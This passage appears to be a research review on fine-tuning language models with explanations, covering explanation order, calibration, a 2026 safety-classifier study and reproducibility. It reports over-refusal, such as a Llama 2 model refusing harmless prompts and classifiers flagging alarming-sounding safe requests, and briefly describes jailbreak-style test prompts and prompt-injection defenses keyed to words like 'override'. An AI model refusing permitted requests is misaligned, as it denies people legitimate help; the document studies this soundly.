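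A weaker version of the idea could still be right. A student model that assigns low probability to the correct answer will probably assign low probability to the explanation too, which would add to the loss on hard questions. Researchers could test this directly by giving those questions more weight in label-only training and checking whether accuracy rises by the same amount.

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, offer a different account, supported by an experiment in which the loss covered only the explanation. They showed ten models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, about 3,500 mathematics problems with correct answers, and trained them to write the justification that follows but not the answers themselves. Across nine benchmarks, the models' answers were more accurate than before in 91% of cases. Part of that gain came from the prompt, which told the models to justify their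 answers afterwards. The trained models did better than models without this training that were given the same prompt in 73% of cases.

Training on the explanations alone was enough to change the answers. Sin and colleagues suggest that the model already computes information for the justification that follows while it produces the answer.

Who wrote the explanations also mattered. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, scored 40.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions before this training. It reached 45.2% after training on its own justifications but dropped to 36.4% after training on a stronger model's. *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also reports better results from self-written explanations than from a much stronger model's. Its models trained on explanations placed after reference translations,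 and they learned to translate better while keeping most of the general abilities that ordinary fine-tuning on translations damages. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a model close to its earlier state, even if the explanations add little new information.

### When explaining first lowers accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation-first order on a much wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B separately on each of 18 datasets, covering tasks including mathematics, common sense, sentiment, paraphrase detection and NLI. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept only explanations that led to the correct answer.

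Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets compared with label-only training. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell by 9.2 points, or 4.7 after a search for better training settings. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets.

The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten outputs per question, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. If eight of ten agree, the confidence is 80%, and a well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of such questions. They grouped answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the mismatch:

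ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better.

Explaining first gave better calibration than label-only training on 12 datasets. Since accuracy fell on 11 of the 18, at least five datasets must have had lower accuracy and better calibration at once. The fitted relationship between the two changes is

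improvement in ECE = 0.75 × (change in accuracy) + 0.046,

with both changes as fractions. By this formula, calibration still improves as long as accuracy falls by less than about six points. The correlation is very high (0.97), but the four mathematics datasets lie far from the others and have a strong influence on the line. Part of the relationship is also automatic. A model that is confidently wrong on most arithmetic problems has a large ECE, which shrinks as soon as the model starts getting them right.

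Whether a dataset benefits from explanations seems to depend on task difficulty. The lower the accuracy of label-only training, the more explanations helped, and the fitted line has its break-even point at a label-only accuracy of about 84%. (The paper prints the line's equation with a plus sign, but the trend it describes requires a minus.) Some of this trend is expected, because a dataset with high label-only accuracy has little room for improvement.

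To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the explanations on three datasets with equally long sequences of blank symbols. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so the content of the explanations had caused the harm. They then read 100 explanations from cases where the explaining model was wrong and the label-only model was right. Of these, 57 contained faulty reasoning, 18 missed the point, 23 only restated the question, and only two were followed by an answer that did not follow from the explanation. One explanation that missed the point was for a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference. The model discussed the company's decisions and classified the story as business, but the correct category was science and technology.

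### How much of the loss the label receives

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, found that explanations can also hurt when they come after the label. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language-understanding task. A commercial model, Hunyuan-turbo, received the correct labels and wrote about 250,000 explanations. The students were Qwen1.5 chat models of four sizes. The table shows average scores on five tasks for three of the sizes, over three training runs:

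| Training | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Explanation before the label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Explanation after the label | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Separate examples, shared loss | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

The last two rows use separate examples for labels and explanations, as in distilling step-by-step. With a shared loss, training averages over all tokens in a batch. If a label is one token long and its explanation is 36, the label makes up less than 3% of the tokens. The separate-loss method averages over label tokens and over explanation tokens, then adds the two results, so a long explanation doesn't reduce the label's weight. Using separate losses was the only method that consistently beat label-only training, and weighting the two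 losses equally worked best.

The bottom two rows differ only in how the losses combine, so the result with separate losses suggests that explanations after the label did badly at least partly because the label received too little weight. Results on the individual tasks also suggest this. At each of the three model sizes, explanations after the label lowered scores the most on the task with the longest explanations, where the 7-billion-weight model lost 12 points.

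This may also help explain why the result differs from that of Wadhwa and colleagues, whose explanations were short and whose label-only students were much less accurate on average. Neither group varied explanation length and task difficulty independently, so the cause of the disagreement is still uncertain.

The format at test time also affected scores. Before any fine-tuning, explaining first made almost no difference to the smallest model's score and raised the largest one's by 1.8 points. After training with separate losses, explaining first lowered scores at every size, by 11.5 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest. In 400 examined cases where the 7-billion-weight model was wrong when it explained first but right when it answered directly, most of the errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, and relatively few from faulty logic. A model that comments on the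 whole input has more chances to misread something than one that uses only the decisive words.

Shi and colleagues then tested the models on kinds of task left out of training. Compared with label-only training, training on explanations with separate losses raised the smallest model's score by 0.6 to 14.2 points across four tasks, and the 7-billion-weight model's by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the 7-billion-weight model outperformed an untuned 72-billion-weight model on two of the tasks. On one of these, reading comprehension, it also did so with label-only training, scoring 80.8% with labels only and 81.4% with explanations, against 80.0% for the larger model. Each of these results comes from a single run.

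In results from larger models, the benefit of training on explanations does not simply decline with size. The ten models in *Post-Reasoning*, which had up to 70 billion weights, gained from training on justifications, though usually by only a few points. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) trained two 32-billion-weight models to propose solutions to scientific problems, using reasons extracted from research papers. Adding the reasons improved on solution-only training for one model and made no significant difference for the other. Neither model did better after fine-tuning than before.

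### A small video model

In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) report the most recent result in favour of answering first. They trained a model with 2 billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions about film clips, using about 900 examples on which the model had been undecided between two answers. A model twice its size wrote the explanations, which were at most 20 tokens long. Accuracy was 30.34% before training, 36.34% after training on answers alone and 38.34% after training with the explanation after the answer. Accuracy was 28.00% when unrelated text replaced the explanations. With the explanation first, the model tended to pick the last option, but the paper gives no accuracy for that order.

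The main results table in Singh and colleagues' paper contains patterns that measured accuracies would be very unlikely to produce. The paper compares three ways of choosing training examples. The scores for one of them equal the average of the other two, to within rounding, overall and in all five question categories. For that method, adding explanations raises all six scores by exactly 1.50 points. Until someone explains these patterns or repeats the experiment, the paper adds little to the case for answering first. There is also contrary evidence from other work on vision. Sin and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which fine-tuning on answers followed by explanations did worse than using no explanations.

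### Accuracy is not cue reliance

None of these experiments with machine-written explanations measured reliance on spurious cues. They mostly report accuracy on ordinary test sets, where relying on a cue can raise the score. The calibration results do not measure this reliance either, because a model that relies on a cue can still be well calibrated if the cue is equally reliable in the test data. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* includes ANLI among its 18 datasets, but the researchers also trained on it, and it targets no particular cue. The unseen tasks in the Chinese study test generalization broadly but do not show which features the models used.

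The key-word result could mean that explanations reduce reliance on spurious cues or that they reinforce it. If a few words linking the question to the answer produce most of the gain, explanations may help a student model use the relevant parts of the input. But those words may include the cue, such as "sleeping" in the uniform example, and a gradient method would probably select that word if the model already relied on it. Separating the two possibilities would require training students on full, scrambled and key-word explanations and testing them on HANS or on CAD pairs with edited premises. The closest existing evidence is Ludan and colleagues' planted-cue experiment with explanations written by davinci.

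### Problems that need several steps

Answering first helps mainly on tasks that a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing each token. This much computation is often enough to choose an NLI label or answer a commonsense question.

Suppose instead that a shop has 14 boxes of 12 eggs, 18 eggs are broken, and the rest go into cartons of six. A model that writes 168, then 150, can use each number in the next step to reach 25 cartons. A model that has to answer first must do all three calculations internally, and writing the steps afterwards can't help with that answer. In this case, the model computes the answer by writing the text before it, rather than using that text to justify a label it could have chosen anyway.

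On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-2-7B gained 50.9 points when Zhu and colleagues trained it to write its reasoning first, although the same order lowered its accuracy on most of the other datasets. In *Post-Reasoning*, the best open model solved only 46.7% of the GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately, and 47.5% after training on justifications. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that problems requiring a long search may still need reasoning before the answer.

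A student also has to be capable enough to get the steps right. GPT-2 Large scored 6.1% on GSM8K when trained on labels only, 7.0% with the reasoning before the answer and 6.6% with it after. Because such small models fail at nearly all of these problems in any format, their results offer little guidance on training larger models for mathematics.

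## A safety classifier that gives a reason after its verdict, 2026

The distillation experiments mostly measured accuracy on ordinary test sets. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues at Fiddler AI also tested their models on harmless requests that look harmful, where relying on alarming words should lead to mistakes. Their models have 400 million weights, read a single user prompt and label it safe or unsafe, as a filter in front of a chatbot might.

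One version of the model writes only this verdict. Another also writes a one-sentence reason after it, which makes it a predict-then-explain model.

People labelled the training prompts, and a language model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct, wrote the reasons. Given each prompt and its label, it wrote a sentence about what the prompt asks for and why that warrants the label. For a prompt about local traffic congestion, the sentence describes a neutral request for information to help someone plan their travel. The researchers checked 50 random reasons and judged that none would fit another prompt with the same label, so these reasons are more specific than many in e-SNLI.

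The study's main purpose was to compare two training methods, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only a pair of small matrices added beside each large weight matrix. Here the small matrices held 8.1 million weights, whereas full fine-tuning adjusted all 396 million of the model's weights. The researchers expected LoRA to do poorly with a target as long as a sentence and fall further behind full fine-tuning, but the opposite happened.

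### Accuracy with and without reasons

All the models were trained on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset of prompts people had sent to language models. The in-domain test used 1,709 other prompts from the same dataset. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts the model flags and the share of safe prompts it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | In domain | Adversarial mix | Real chat traffic | Harmless prompts flagged | Toxic prompts flagged |
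|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, verdict only | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| LoRA, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, verdict only | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, verdict and reason | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |

These are averages over 15 training runs for each verdict-only model and nine for each model with reasons.

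Training on reasons raised in-domain accuracy by 4.0 points under LoRA (95% interval 2.6 to 5.4) and by 1.3 points under full fine-tuning, where the interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 2.54).

Adding reasons may have helped LoRA partly by compensating for too high a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When the researchers retrained the verdict-only model at half the rate, its accuracy rose by 1.67 points, to 80.4%. Against that baseline, the gain from reasons shrinks to 2.3 points. They did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate, so it might have improved too. In a full search over learning rates for a different kind of model, an encoder with a small classifier on top, LoRA worked best at a quarter of the planned rate, and tuning alone brought it level with full fine-tuning. The paper reports only in-domain accuracy for the retrained verdict-only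 model, so it is unclear how much of the difference in the other columns depends on the learning rate.

#### Adversarial prompts

The gains on the adversarial mix were larger, and similar for both training methods (13.3 points with LoRA and 11.0 with full fine-tuning). This test has 15,000 synthetic prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. About 62% are adversarial, meaning they are written like jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Only some of these prompts are harmful. The rest of the test is plain requests.

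The verdict-writing models process only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, and 81% of the harmful adversarial prompts are longer than that, so the models often have to classify a request from its opening. The limit affects the versions with and without reasons equally, so the comparison between them is still fair.

The overall score does not show that reasons helped the models catch more jailbreaks. For the harmful adversarial prompts alone, the results were too uncertain to establish whether reasons changed the share missed under either kind of training. Alderete and colleagues compared prompts of different lengths and concluded that the cut did not alter the effect of reasons. But the intervals in that comparison were at least 34 points wide, so it could have missed a substantial difference.

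#### Harmless prompts

The biggest change was on OR-Bench's harmless prompts that look harmful. Under LoRA, adding reasons cut the share wrongly flagged as unsafe from 66.0% to 29.1%. The model also caught more of the benchmark's 655 toxic prompts, so it was not simply flagging less of everything. The gap between the rates at which it flagged toxic and harmless prompts grew from 16 points to 59.

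These rates varied widely between training runs. Under LoRA, the standard deviation was about 15 points both with and without reasons, so a single run would give a poor estimate. The average drop of 36.9 points is still clear (95% interval: 23.5 to 50.3). Under full fine-tuning, the drop of 11.5 points was too small to distinguish reliably from variation between runs.

The fully fine-tuned encoder, trained only on labels without any reasons, did about as well. It scored 84.6% in domain and 69.6% on the adversarial mix, and flagged 27.1% of the harmless prompts. It could read up to 256 tokens, which may have helped on the adversarial mix, but the harmless prompts all fit within 128.

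Among the eight trained models in the main experiment, those with higher in-domain accuracy over-flagged less, with one exception near the bottom. The reasons may therefore have reduced over-flagging by making the decoder a better classifier overall, which would not require a special effect on how it treats alarming words.

### What the replacement texts removed

To find out which part of a reason helps, the researchers replaced the reasons in the LoRA model's training data with three other kinds of text. The last row shows the original reasons for comparison.

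| Text after the verdict | What the replacement removes | In-domain accuracy | Gain kept | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole reason | 78.7 | – | 66.0 |
| The same fixed sentence every time | Content, agreement with the label, and any lasting training signal | 78.2 | None | 58.1 |
| Reason for another prompt, any label | Content about this prompt, and agreement with the label | 80.3 | 42% | 44.3 |
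| Reason for another prompt, same label | Content about this prompt | 81.1 | 60% | 40.7 |
| Reason for this prompt | Nothing | 82.7 | 100% | 29.1 |

The fixed sentence is a remark about the verdict that applies equally to every prompt, and it is as long as an average reason (34 tokens). Adding it brought no gain, so a longer target alone is not enough. But the model learned to reproduce it within a few hundred training steps, after which the sentence contributed almost nothing to the loss. The reassigned reasons stayed hard to predict until the end of training, so they kept changing the weights.

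Three simple accounts of the gain make different predictions:

- If it came only from content about the particular prompt, both kinds of reassigned reason should have lost all of it.
- If it came only from agreement between the reason and the label, reasons with the same label should have kept all of it and reasons with any label none.
- If it came only from the lasting training signal, both should have kept all of it.

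Both kept part of the gain, which fits none of the three alone but would fit a combination. For example, varied text of any kind might provide some of the benefit, and text that matches the prompt might provide the rest.

There is only weak evidence that it matters whether the reason agrees with the label. The two kinds of reassigned reason differ by about 0.7 points in accuracy, or about 1.3 standard errors given the reported variation between runs.

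The percentages in the table also depend heavily on the baseline. The verdict-only model trained at half the learning rate scored 80.4%, slightly more than the model trained on reasons taken from prompts with any label. Against that baseline, training on those reasons kept none of the gain, though that model might also have scored higher at a lower rate. The researchers also ran the replacements on a later version of their software than the original models. They calculated that a shift of 0.16 points between versions would remove the apparent benefit of reasons taken from prompts with any label, and their checks could not rule out a shift that small for LoRA.

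The conclusion that real reasons work better than reassigned ones broadly agrees with the 2022 and 2023 controls. Scrambled explanations kept most of their benefit in the 2024 distillation study, so a reason's words seem to matter more when they come from the right example. None of the new replacements tests the idea that explanations concentrate training on hard examples.

The models trained on reassigned reasons largely stopped fitting their reasons to the prompt. When a reassigned reason could come from a prompt with a different label, the model wrote only one distinct reason for every 100 test prompts and nearly always used the same reasons after both verdicts. Its reasons therefore can't explain its verdicts, but it still flagged far fewer harmless prompts than the model trained on verdicts alone.

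### Do alarming words cause the over-flagging?

Flagging harmless prompts resembles relying on a spurious cue. A word such as "kill" probably appears more often in unsafe prompts than in safe ones, but it does not make a prompt unsafe by itself. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a hand-written set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, contrasts killing a person with killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. It also objected to a question about where to buy a can of coke.

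Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words regardless of context. They suspect that words like "killing" occurred mostly in unsafe contexts during Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because the training data is not public. If so, the problem is much like the one with "sleeping" in SNLI.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same weakness on a larger scale. The researchers had a language model write toxic prompts and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts likely to trigger a refusal, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least two of three other models labeled it safe.

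A classifier that relies on words like "knife" would flag many of these prompts, but it could also flag them for other reasons. A language model wrote the prompts, and they differ from the training data in style and topic. The training data may also have led the classifiers to flag too many prompts, since 59.1% of its prompts were unsafe, compared with 52.8% in the in-domain test. Alderete and colleagues showed that for the models with a separate classifier on top, changing the threshold for flagging would not be enough to match the 8-billion-weight model. They could not run this analysis on the models that write their verdicts, because those do not output a score.

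To show that a word causes the error, an experiment must change only that word. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text a model processes. They inserted into harmless prompts either a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", or, as a control, an unrelated technical term of similar length. The attack words raised false refusals by up to 50%, and the control words did not. This is good evidence that safety training can teach a model to rely on single words, although the task and models differed from those discussed here.

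Two 2026 papers offer related but less direct evidence. *Safety Reconstructed* compares safety classifiers on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. It reports that false alarms from the Granite classifier rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three. Two other classifiers had no false alarms at any level, so training a safety classifier does not inevitably produce this problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* studies chat models. It removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts, leaving ordinary phrasing that the model had learned to associate with refusal. Harmless questions that the model refused were closer to this phrasing in its internal representations than questions it answered. This is consistent with cue reliance, but similarity alone does not show that the phrasing caused the refusals.

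Even if alarming words cause much of the over-flagging, reasons might reduce it in some way other than drawing the model's attention to what makes an alarming request harmless. Reasons written for unrelated prompts should not have that effect, yet under LoRA they still produced 59% to 69% of the drop in over-flagging. Applying Li and colleagues' word-insertion test to models trained with and without reasons would test much more directly whether reasons make the model rely less on alarming words.

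The Fiddler AI study also suggests that training with reasons makes the classifier more broadly robust. Putting the whole prompt in capitals lowered in-domain accuracy by 16.4 points for the verdict-only LoRA model and by 8.3 points for the model trained with reasons. Capitals don't change the prompt's meaning, so the reasons made the classifier less sensitive to an irrelevant feature. However, this is an automatic perturbation, and the model splits capitalised text into different tokens, so the errors may not come from a cue in the training data.

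### The model that wrote the reasons

The researchers also had Ministral 3 8B classify the prompts with instructions but no training. It scored 76.8% to 78.9% in domain, depending on how it gave its answer, below both LoRA and full fine-tuning with reasons. On the adversarial mix it scored 73.2% to 77.9%, above every trained model. It wrongly flagged only 2.0% to 2.6% of the harmless prompts while catching at least 93% of the toxic ones. The LoRA model with reasons flagged more than ten times as many harmless prompts, so training on reasons closed only part of the gap with the untrained model.

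The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, since the larger model has about twenty times as many weights and may have been trained on the test sets. It also received up to 211 tokens of each prompt, compared with 128 for the smaller models that write their verdicts. OR-Bench probably favors the larger model, because large language models decided which prompts were harmless enough to include, and another large model is likely to classify them the same way. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts may still be toxic, so the 8-billion-weight model is already close to the lowest error rate the benchmark can measure.

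The model that wrote the reasons had strong results itself, which suggests another possible source of the smaller models' gains. Its reasons for safe but alarming prompts may pass on some of its ability to identify what is harmful. The benefit would then depend on having a capable teacher model, and human explanations might not produce the same effect. The reassigned reasons test this only partly, because the same model wrote them. The study did not test reasons written by people or by another model.

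### An earlier classifier with the same order

In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights, to judge a conversation and then explain its judgment. Two larger language models wrote the explanations after seeing the correct labels. *ThinkGuard* came before the work of Alderete and colleagues, who write that they found no earlier safety classifier trained on a reason after its verdict.

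Training with explanations, rather than labels alone, helped more on data from other sources than on in-domain data. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 rose from 56.0 to 63.5 on ToxicChat, the source of the real chat traffic in the 2026 study, and from 73.8 to 78.7 on a set that includes adversarial prompts. It barely changed on a third outside set. In domain, F1 fell from 83.7 to 82.3, although accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.2%.

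Wen and colleagues also compared the two orders, which the Fiddler AI study did not. With 15,000 training examples, the label-first model reached 81.2% accuracy and the explanation-first model 78.1%. With 9,000 examples, the label-first model was 2.7 points more accurate but had a slightly lower F1. The paper reports no measure of variation between training runs. The comparison also covers only in-domain data, so it does not show which model would flag fewer harmless prompts.

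## Which of these results can be reproduced

Many of the effects in these studies are only a few points, and several come from a single training run per condition. Other researchers can rerun the released code to see whether it produces the published numbers, rebuild the experiment from the paper's description to see whether the result depends on something the paper leaves out, or test the same claim on other models to see how widely it applies.

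Researchers use the words "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) compares six sets of definitions and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its own definitions of the two words.

### How often repeated experiments match

Belz and colleagues collected published attempts to repeat language-processing experiments under the same conditions. The attempts covered 549 scores and produced a new value for 513 of them. Only 77 of the new values matched the original exactly. The paper reports this as 14.03% of the 513, but 77 is 15.0% of 513 and 14.03% of all 549, which includes the 36 scores with no new value.

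An exact match is a strict standard, since a different random seed can change a score slightly. But about three in five of the changed scores differed from the original value by more than 1%, and about one in four by more than 5%. The new score was worse in 258 cases and better in 178.

Changes of this size matter here because BART-Large's gain of 1.75 points on CAD, one of its better results, is about 2.5% of the baseline score. The gain could still remain if a rerun moved both scores in the same direction. Belz and colleagues compared scores one at a time, so their figure does not show how often a difference between two methods was reproduced. A survey they cite comes closer to measuring this. Researchers in it reported reaching different conclusions in 24.9% of attempts to reproduce their own results and 56.7% of attempts to reproduce another team's.

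The 513 scores are also not a random sample, because people chose which papers to repeat. Most of the exact matches seem to come from one study, which accounts for 60 identical scores. In that study, a master's student reran ten papers with available code and data, under an eight-hour time limit.

A result can be repeatable and still misleading, because a model that relies on a spurious cue will usually rely on it again when someone reruns the code. One team recreated six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. One score was identical to the original, the other five were within 0.036, and the ranking did not change. But the competition data contained accidental clues to the answers, and the systems scored much lower on a corrected version.

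Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, measured how often researchers offer their code. They analysed 10,405 checklists that authors filled in when submitting papers to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported a link to their code in 45.9% of the checklists, but nobody checked these answers. At a machine-learning conference where reviewers did check, the share fell from 38.8% to 27.7%. From this, Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true figure for accepted papers in their data might be 32.8%. More authors may have released code by the time of publication, as about two-thirds to three-quarters did at two machine-learning conferences in 2019. None of these figures measures whether the code runs.

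In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran code to try to reproduce one result from each of 24 papers published from 2018 to 2022, all with public code and data. They allowed two hours for setup and four hours of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). They report success with three papers, although an appendix lists four, one of which they dropped because it was too quick for their purposes. Some failures came from discrepancies in the results or incomplete documentation, and others from long training times or software that did not suit their computers. The figure therefore measures what a team can reproduce with little time and computing, and some of the other 20 papers might be reproducible with more time.

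Next, 93 students tried to reproduce the three papers' results, and on average they came within 3% of the published accuracy. Getting the code ready took them from under an hour to nearly 30 hours. Differences in skill explained at most 18.5% of the variation in setup time, and Storks and colleagues conclude that the papers' documentation and code mattered more.

### What the main studies provide

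The table lists what five of the main studies offer to someone who wants to repeat them.

| Study | Code | Data and models | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues (2018) | On GitHub, with links to three trained models | e-SNLI is public | 5 |
| Ross and colleagues (2022) | On GitHub | Public data; BART, GPT-2 and T5 have open weights | 5 for NLI, 10 for commonsense questions |
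| Ludan and colleagues (2023) | On GitHub | Public data; GPT-3 models withdrawn; T5, BART and OPT have open weights | Not stated; one score per condition |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | On GitHub | LLaMA-2-7B has open weights; the model that wrote the explanations is withdrawn | Not stated in the description of the setup |
| Alderete and colleagues (2026) | Public release pending in October 2026 | Aegis 2.0 is public; the classifiers start from open-weight models | 15, or 9 for models trained with reasons |

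The published e-SNLI code requires Python 2.7, which has been unsupported since 2020, and PyTorch 0.3.1. Anyone rerunning it has to recreate an old software environment or adapt the code to a new one.

The repository's trained models, which are the predict-first model and the two networks of the attention pipeline, could save much of that work. Someone who got them running could measure their reliance on cues, which the 2018 paper did not do, by testing them on HANS or CAD without further training. They would still have to train a label-only baseline for comparison, because the listed downloads don't include one.

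The e-SNLI data is easier to get. Copies are available through Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "esnli"* and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. TensorFlow's copy has 549,367 training pairs, while Ross and colleagues report 549,339 for the SNLI training set. The difference of 28 pairs is too small to affect the results, but because the counts can differ, anyone replicating the work should say which copy they used.

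Ross and colleagues' code is in the repository rationale_robustness, which is easy to confuse with *rationale robustness*, the repository for Chen, He and colleagues' 2022 study of models that select highlights.

The main obstacle to repeating the Ross study is the computing needed to train more than 700 models, which the paper lists as the main limitation for replication. The NLI experiments took 360 runs, covering six models, six training-set sizes, two kinds of training and five seeds. The commonsense experiments took another 360, with three training-set sizes and ten seeds. The search for learning rates and the tests with other explanations required further runs.

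A partial rerun would take much less compute. Comparing labels only, real explanations and reassigned explanations on BART-Large, with 1,000 examples each, takes 15 runs once the learning rates are known. Those runs would be enough to check the gain on CAD, the most informative result in the paper.

Alderete and colleagues intend to release their code, the analysis plans they fixed in advance, and records of each run. Readers could use the run records to recalculate the averages and the variation between seeds without training anything. None of the other four papers includes this commitment.

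### The withdrawn GPT-3 models

Nobody can now rerun Ludan and colleagues' main results, which came from davinci. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI shut down ada, babbage, curie and davinci on 4 January 2024, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned. It recommended a different model, davinci-002, as the replacement for davinci, but stopped new fine-tuning on that model in October 2024 and scheduled its shutdown for 28 September 2026.

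Moving the experiment to a newer OpenAI model is not a lasting solution either. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new jobs.

Repeating the experiment would have been cheap while the models were available. Ludan and colleagues paid about $5 to fine-tune davinci on 1,000 examples with labels alone, $7 with explanations, and $1 to test each model. At those prices, the 40 models used for the main table cost about $280. Five runs of each would have cost about $1,400 and shown how much davinci's scores vary between runs, which might have explained why some of the paper's tables are inconsistent.

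The study's open-weight models are still available, but they support the method much less well. This table averages over the four datasets and four main planted cues:

| Model | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with explanations | Prediction-cue correlation, labels only → with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (withdrawn) | 75.1 | 81.4 | 0.39 → 0.20 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 61.7 | 62.2 | 0.49 → 0.30 |
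| T5-Base | 62.0 | 49.7 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| BART-Base | 55.4 | 49.2 | 0.66 → 0.50 |

The correlation with the cue fell for every model, but only davinci gained much accuracy. These open models are far smaller than davinci, so their results do not contradict the claim that large models benefit. However, repeating the experiments exactly on the models that are still available would show little or no gain in accuracy.

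In the OPT comparison, the models trained with explanations and the label-only models also differed in their training settings, which could account for some of the differences attributed to explanations. On SBIC, the learning rate was six times as high with explanations. On each of the other three datasets, the number of passes through the data differed, and on two of them the learning rate did too.

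The code is in the GitHub repository *Explanation-based Finetuning*, under the account taidnguyen. It has scripts for planting a cue of any strength, reassigning explanations and fine-tuning each family of models, so someone could apply the method to a new open-weight model without starting from scratch. But running the example commands as written would not reproduce the paper's results. The T5 command trains on 100 examples for five passes, whereas the paper used 1,000 examples and four passes, and the OPT command uses a smaller model than the paper did.

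The sample output on the repository's page does not match the paper either. The output is in a file named for the present-tense cue on e-SNLI, and it shows an accuracy of 86.4% and a correlation of 0.205. The paper's main table gives 86.6% and 0.055 for that cue. But the sample command uses the sentence-length cue, so it is unclear which run produced the output.

Withdrawn models also affect studies that used them only to write explanations. Zhu and colleagues generated their explanations with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI shut down in September 2024. Other researchers can train on those explanations if the text was saved and they have it, but they can't generate new ones with the same model to test how much the results depend on the particular sample.

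### Details that a rebuild needs

In the repeated experiments that Belz and colleagues reviewed, scores often depended on details as small as the treatment of rare words or upper-case letters. Training on explanations adds several details of its own:

| Detail | Choices in these studies | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order and separator text | Ross and colleagues: label, "explanation:", explanation. Ludan and colleagues: usually "Thoughts:", explanation, "Answer:", label | Label-first usually scored higher where one study tested both orders; nobody has isolated the separator |
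| Loss weighting | One average over all tokens, or separate averages for label and explanation | Separate averages added 6.6 points for the smallest model in the Chinese study and 0.8 for the largest |
| Label-only rows | Ross and colleagues mixed them in; Jang and Lukasiewicz left them out | Mixing them in gave better results in Ross and colleagues' early trials |
| Checkpoint selection | Ross and colleagues chose by label accuracy; Ludan and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes | No study here measured it |
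| Learning rate | Chosen separately for each condition, or the same for all | Halving it raised a label-only safety classifier by 1.67 points |
| Seeds | From one to 15 | One part of HANS ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across 100 runs of the same training |

The separator affects scoring. Ross and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the correct label. Under such a rule, a model that chooses the right label but puts it in the wrong place, or never finishes its explanation, scores zero on that item. Without the exact target text and scoring rule, another team cannot tell whether a model failed to learn the task or the format.

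Checkpoint selection matters because a model's labels and explanations may peak in quality at different points in training. Explanations contain many more tokens than labels, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest total loss would mostly favour good explanations. Ross and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by label accuracy for all models, including those trained on explanations.

A fair comparison also requires tuning the learning rate equally carefully for each condition. Ross and colleagues tried three rates with one seed for every combination of model, training-set size and kind of training, then used the best rate for the other seeds. If they had tuned only the models trained on explanations, part of any gain could have come from the tuning. Chance is a bigger problem when each condition is run only once. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which single-run comparisons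 showed an improvement that did not exist about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

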